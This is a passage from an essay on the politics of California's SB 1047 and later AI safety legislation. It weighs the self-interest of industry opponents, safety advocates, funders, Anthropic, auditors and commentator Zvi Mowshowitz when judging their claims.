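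The firm did not necessarily start every claim in the chain. Mowshowitz was already answering the misreading of the shutdown rule in May, a month before Midha's interview. The members of Congress also made their own mistake about whether the bill required companies to follow voluntary federal guidance. Supporters of the bill repeated one another too. Lovely called the shutdown claim false largely because of Wiener's assurance, and so overlooked the gap in the June text.

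Another test is whether speakers apply their stated reasons consistently. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in a four-page letter. Mowshowitz found only one specific objection in it, that Congress and not a state should regulate such matters. Yet OpenAI supported AB 3211, another California bill, which required companies to mark AI-generated images, audio and video. OpenAI said states had a role to play on that subject. It could argue that catastrophic weapons are a national security matter and fake videos are not, but a general objection to state regulation cannot explain both positions.

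Mowshowitz suggested that OpenAI might have wanted to head off other bills, or to gain an advantage from a watermarking tool it had already built. The second explanation is doubtful because the tool marked text, which the revised AB 3211 no longer covered. The test therefore shows that OpenAI's stated reason was incomplete, but not what the real reason was.

In June, Midha of Andreessen Horowitz called SB 1047 "blatant regulatory capture" that would help large technology companies at the expense of small ones. In August, the firm cited opposition from "nearly every major developer and investor" as evidence against the bill. If large companies expected to benefit, it is odd that so many of them opposed it. The two claims do not strictly contradict each other, because a rule can burden large companies and still hurt small ones more.

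### Dean Ball's rebuttal

Some criticism of the bill had little to do with Andreessen Horowitz. Ball argued that the bill could in effect outlaw new open-source AI, and Mowshowitz replied that this depended on a "maximalist anti-realist reading" of the text. In *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* (2024), Ball answered that he was simply reading the text. The rebuttal appeared in February, when the bill was new and did not yet have a $100 million minimum.

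Ball was right on several points. Mowshowitz had denied that the bill imposed precautions before training, but Ball quoted a passage that began "Before initiating training" and listed nine. Ball also expected open models to catch up with the leading ones, which would bring small companies under the bill. His example was Mistral, a French startup less than a year old that he thought had fewer than 50 employees. The $100 million minimum later addressed much of this objection. Ball conceded that he should have written "new open-source foundation models," meaning large models that others build on.

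Ball was less convincing on perjury. He wrote that developers who wrongly declared a model safe risked four years in jail, then acknowledged that perjury usually requires knowing that a statement is false.

Ball's most lasting objection was about enforcement. Mowshowitz had argued that officials and courts apply laws with common sense, and that otherwise everyone would be in jail. Ball asked whose common sense would decide, since agencies often stretch their powers and a startup can go bankrupt before it wins in court. The legislature later dropped the new regulatory agency from the bill, which reduced this risk but left the attorney general with considerable discretion. Mowshowitz's emphasis also shifted, from faulting critics in February for reading the bill too literally to faulting them by August for not reading it closely enough. The text had improved in between, but Ball's worry about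 how officials would use it still deserved an answer.

### The veto and SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, he objected that the bill regulated models by their size rather than by the risk of how people used them, so it could miss small models in dangerous settings. Midha had also wanted the law to focus on misuse, but Newsom's objection did not depend on the firm's claims about jail or impossible proof.

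A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill that Wiener also wrote. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It omits SB 1047's annual audits, shutdown rule and duty of reasonable care. Its heaviest requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Because SB 1047 never took effect, nobody can check whether it would have driven startups away or stopped companies from releasing open models, and Mowshowitz's offer to bet against an exodus cannot be settled. SB 53 is a poor substitute test, since companies that accept a duty to publish safety plans might still have left because of audits and liability. The firm made one forecast with a deadline, that the number of models covered by SB 1047 would "at least triple within the year," but it based this on a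 count of three covered models when the correct count was zero.

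## Whether the same discount applies to AI safety advocates

SB 1047's supporters had interests too. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that co-sponsored the bill, depends on donors who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. If that fear faded, its staff could lose their jobs, and researchers known for warning about the danger would lose standing. Some supporters might also profit from safety work required by law. A reader who discounts Andreessen Horowitz's word because of its investments should also discount the word of the bill's supporters.

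Brian Chau wrote in *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* (2024) that SB 1047 served only "AI Doom's billionaire donors," who were paying the salaries at the Center for AI Safety. But he also described those donors as people who believe in human extinction. So by his own account they were acting on a belief he found absurd, and he did not say how the bill would make them money.

Casado's version is harder to answer. He used the phrase "bootleggers and baptists" to dismiss a list of well-known people who had signed a warning about AI. The phrase comes from an economist's account of laws against selling liquor on Sundays, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported because the laws increased their sales. Nearly everyone campaigning for a rule can be sincere even if someone else profits from it.

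### Safety money in Washington

Bordelon (2023) reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation had also given the think tank RAND more than $15 million that year. RAND's chief executive recommended that Congress consider licensing AI developers, which critics thought would protect the leading companies from competition.

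Moskovitz had invested in one of those companies, Anthropic, in 2021. An Open Philanthropy official sat on Anthropic's board, and the foundation's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president.

Open Philanthropy denied that money motivated it. Moskovitz pledged to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy, and a spokesperson argued that rules on the most advanced models would burden rich companies and spare small ones. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had also publicly opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners." The pledge makes personal profit a poor explanation for Moskovitz's giving, although a foundation with more to give away also has more influence. The main critics in Bordelon's reporting had their own interest, since they wanted Congress to work on present harms such as biased systems and were competing with the foundation's grantees for lawmakers'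 attention.

### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

The clearest financial conflict on the safety side involved Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. On July 19, Pirate Wires (2024) reported that he had co-founded Gray Swan, a company launched that week whose products seemed suited to the audits SB 1047 would require.

Six days later, Gray Swan (2024) replied that it was not an auditing company and would not design products to meet the bill's audit rules. It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser, "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict." Hendrycks said the same on X, according to Fortune (2024).

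The company's assurance about its products deserves the usual discount. Giving up the shares is better evidence because it cost Hendrycks something. He did it only after the article appeared, so it can't show that the shares had never influenced him. But he kept arguing for the bill that summer after he could no longer profit from it through Gray Swan, which is hard to explain if the shares were his main reason. He also told Time that he held no equity in Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which he advises for $1 a year. He still has an interest he can't divest, because his job and reputation depend on people taking AI risk seriously.

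### Mowshowitz's replies

In *AI #64*, under the heading "Those That Assume Everyone Is Talking Their Books," Mowshowitz turned the accusation back on advocates of unrestricted open models. He granted that many of them act on "deeply held principle," but wrote that if anyone is talking their book about open models, it is probably one of them. This reply is weak because he was guessing at motives himself while complaining about people who assume bad ones, and because the exchange he was discussing began with Khosla, whose investment in OpenAI gave him a reason to favor closed models.

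He did better in August 2024, when he answered people who objected to SB 1047 because of who was behind it. He said the backers' motives had no bearing on what the bill would do. He also said that an early version of AB 3211, the watermarking bill, would have done far more harm but caused little uproar because its purpose was to stop deepfakes.

That works for anything a reader can check in the text, but supporters also made predictions, and a supporter's forecast of what a law will cost needs the same discount as an opponent's. Mowshowitz, for example, expected the bill's audits to be affordable. His evidence was a prediction market that gave an 81 percent chance of an audit costing less than $500,000, though he called the market very lightly traded.

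When Musk endorsed the bill, Mowshowitz had to judge an ally with a stake in the outcome. Some opponents decided Musk wanted to hurt xAI's competitors. Mowshowitz thought he was sincere, since he had talked about the danger for years and had helped found OpenAI because of it. The bill would also have applied to xAI if it trained a large enough model. These are good reasons to think Musk believed in the danger, but a company trying to catch up can still gain from rules that slow everyone down. Mowshowitz conceded that critics had a point when they asked why someone so worried had started an AI company.

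Musk had also said that supporting the bill was a tough call. Mowshowitz took this as a good sign because he thinks people who say they are conflicted are usually sincere. He named an opponent of the bill as another example. Admitting doubt does tend to annoy an advocate's allies. But doubt is easy to fake, and advocates who have none will learn to express some if readers reward it.

Mowshowitz is less even-handed when he explains why his opponents hold their views. In July 2024 he said much of the vocal opposition to SB 1047 came from a purely selfish business strategy by Andreessen Horowitz and its allies. Yet he had just noted that many of the vocal critics were committed libertarians, at least about technology, which would explain their opposition without such a strategy. If Musk's long public record is evidence that he means what he says, so is Marc Andreessen's long public record of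 arguing that society should build more technology and restrict it less.

But Mowshowitz has also objected to some AI rules. He opposed AB 3211 even after amendments removed its worst parts. In *AI #64* he wrote that regulating each use of AI separately, as he thought the European Union was doing, could easily be worse than having no rules.

### Sacrifice and selection

A reader who applies the same standard to both sides may still have reason to discount safety advocates less, because some of them have given up money to speak. According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic over the dangers of AI two months before his equity would have vested. Skeptics sometimes suggest that AI companies' employees exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful, but Coxon told Axios that he no longer had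 "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." He did gain attention from his resignation post, which drew more than 115 million views, though he could hardly have expected that much.

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, although he expected to lose equity that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take vested equity away from former employees. His refusal is still good evidence of sincerity, because he expected to lose the money when he refused.

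Neither case shows that the speaker is right about AI. Reporters also have little reason to write about a researcher who looks at the same risks, concludes they are manageable and stays in the job.

Some people worried about AI long before anyone would pay them to, so the money can't have caused their belief. But donors can bias a field without changing anyone's mind, by choosing whom to pay.

Suppose 100 researchers honestly assess a possible danger, and 30 conclude that it is serious while 70 conclude that it isn't. A donor who fears the danger pays 20 of the 30 and two of the 70 to study it full time. Of the field's 22 full-time researchers, 91 percent now think the danger is serious. Nobody has lied, but a survey of the field would find three times the rate of concern that a survey of all 100 would. To correct for this, a reader would have to find out what the other 78 think, and they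 have mostly moved on to other work. AI companies have the same problem in reverse, because people who think that building advanced AI is reckless are less likely to apply for jobs there.

The evidence that safety funders select for belief is mixed. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which ran the fellowships that Open Philanthropy funded, told Bordelon that it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. But he found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the program would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophes. It also said there that the program valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Even without screening, a program like this probably attracts more applicants who already share its funder's concerns.

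### Who spends more

Mowshowitz's comparison of Nvidia to a tiger and the safety lobby to a cat was fair in 2024, at least for lobbying. The Center for AI Safety and the Center for AI Policy each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last quarter of 2023, according to Bordelon's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*. But lobbying figures don't count grants, which account for much of the safety side's influence. Open Philanthropy had given $97 million to one think tank at Georgetown University, and a source in Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* called the money behind AI policy fellows and staff "overwhelmingly lopsided."

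Industry lobbying has grown since then, reaching a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta alone spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026.

Campaign money is much more evenly matched. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two networks of political groups. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, started in August 2025 with around $100 million, and Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz have given it $25 million each. Public First wants stronger safeguards, and its nonprofit arm had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*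 (2026). The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote a state AI safety law and ran for Congress but lost the primary. Public First spent about $15 million to support him, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to oppose him.

People on both sides say that the other has all the money. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, said that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation" in Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The Bores race alone shows that this is false. The blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes, and calls deceptive, a New York Post article that repeated a claim that a network of donors who fear AI had spent $5.9 billion. By the Post's own account, about $611 million of that, roughly a tenth, went to candidates,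 political groups and AI safety organizations. Advocates who raise money have a reason to look outspent, just as the lobbyists of 2024 had a reason to look like winners.

It is also getting harder to tell which money belongs to the safety side. In July, Anthropic gave Public First's nonprofit arm another $20 million (Anthropic, 2026), bringing its total to $40 million, about two-fifths of what the group had then reported raising. Anthropic barred the group from spending the gifts on elections, but they may free up other donors' money for that. Anthropic also spent more than Nvidia on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). Molly White, a researcher who tracks AI campaign spending, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the political fight "really mirrors the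 corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic."

### Anthropic

Anthropic says advanced AI could be catastrophic, and it also sells some of the most advanced AI. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), the company is worth close to $1 trillion.

In August 2024 Anthropic told Governor Newsom that SB 1047's benefits probably exceeded its costs, but it did not formally endorse the bill. One prominent opponent called for a boycott and accused the company of being behind the bill. Mowshowitz said it was not, and thanked Anthropic for the letter. He estimated that the legislature had given the company at least three-quarters of the changes it wanted, and he was baffled that Anthropic resisted almost any enforcement before harm occurred. Anthropic may have sincerely thought such enforcement unwise, but any AI developer would prefer that regulators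 wait until after harm occurs.

A year later David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of frightening people to win rules that would overwhelm startups with paperwork. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reported the accusation along with similar remarks by an OpenAI executive about safety groups. The accusation fits poorly with Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, which spares small companies its heaviest requirements. But Anthropic already published safety plans, so it gave up little by endorsing a law that required them.

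Critics have made the same kind of accusation against Sacks, saying that he took his government job for personal gain. He replied that he had sold his stakes in xAI and the chip startup Groq, according to Haider (2026) in *Trump's AI, Crypto Czar David Sacks Divests Stake In xAI*. Anyone who credits Hendrycks for giving up his Gray Swan shares should also credit Sacks for these sales.

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

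Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's draft AI bill. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that it read like "business interests winning out over its purported safety concerns." Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft turned the company's published proposals into legislative language and left out some things the company wanted. This did not satisfy Mowshowitz (2026), who responded in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He argued that lawmakers treat a draft as what a company is asking for, so Anthropic seemed content with a compromise he would reject even on good terms. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised to revise the bill.

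Sacks thought Anthropic wanted strict rules to hurt its rivals, and Hashim thought it wanted weak ones to protect itself. If self-interest can explain either position, Anthropic's commercial stake does little to predict which rules it will support, so readers have to look at each provision. The limit on blocking models deserves the most suspicion, because it would help any leading developer and resembles what Anthropic asked for in 2024.

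The reaction to the draft shows that safety advocates will discount the word of a company they often side with. But this was an easy test, since Hashim and Mowshowitz were criticizing Anthropic for being too lax, as their own views would lead them to do. Criticizing an ally for exaggerating the danger would be more impressive.

### Auditors, and Mowshowitz himself

Anthropic's draft would rely on independent evaluators to find dangerous models, and the developers could pay them. The payment could not depend on the results, but a developer that disliked a report could hire someone else next time. An evaluator who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks for it. SB 1047 would have created the same problem by having developers hire their own auditors. A clean report from such an evaluator deserves a larger discount than a critical one, because an evaluator who criticizes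 a developer risks losing a client. Evaluators also have a reason to exaggerate the dangers of AI in general, since more fear means more demand for testing. Having a public agency choose the evaluators and pay them from a common fund would remove the reason to be lenient but not the reason to exaggerate.

Mowshowitz also has a stake. Readers who pay for his newsletter presumably think AI matters a lot, and the podcast page for The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison* calls him "the closest thing the field has to a running chronicle." He would lose some of that standing if the danger turned out to be small. He has also written about helping to choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic. These interests are a reason to check his account of a safety group as carefully as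 he checks Andreessen Horowitz's account of a bill, though they don't make him wrong about SB 1047.

Not all of his readers are that careful. One, puzzled that large companies were fighting SB 1047 so hard, wrote that nobody could trust the companies' explanations because Mowshowitz had shown that the companies were mostly distorting the facts. The reader then guessed at the real reasons, suggesting that compliance would slow companies down without making their models much safer. Opponents of the bill had been publicly making much the same argument for months.
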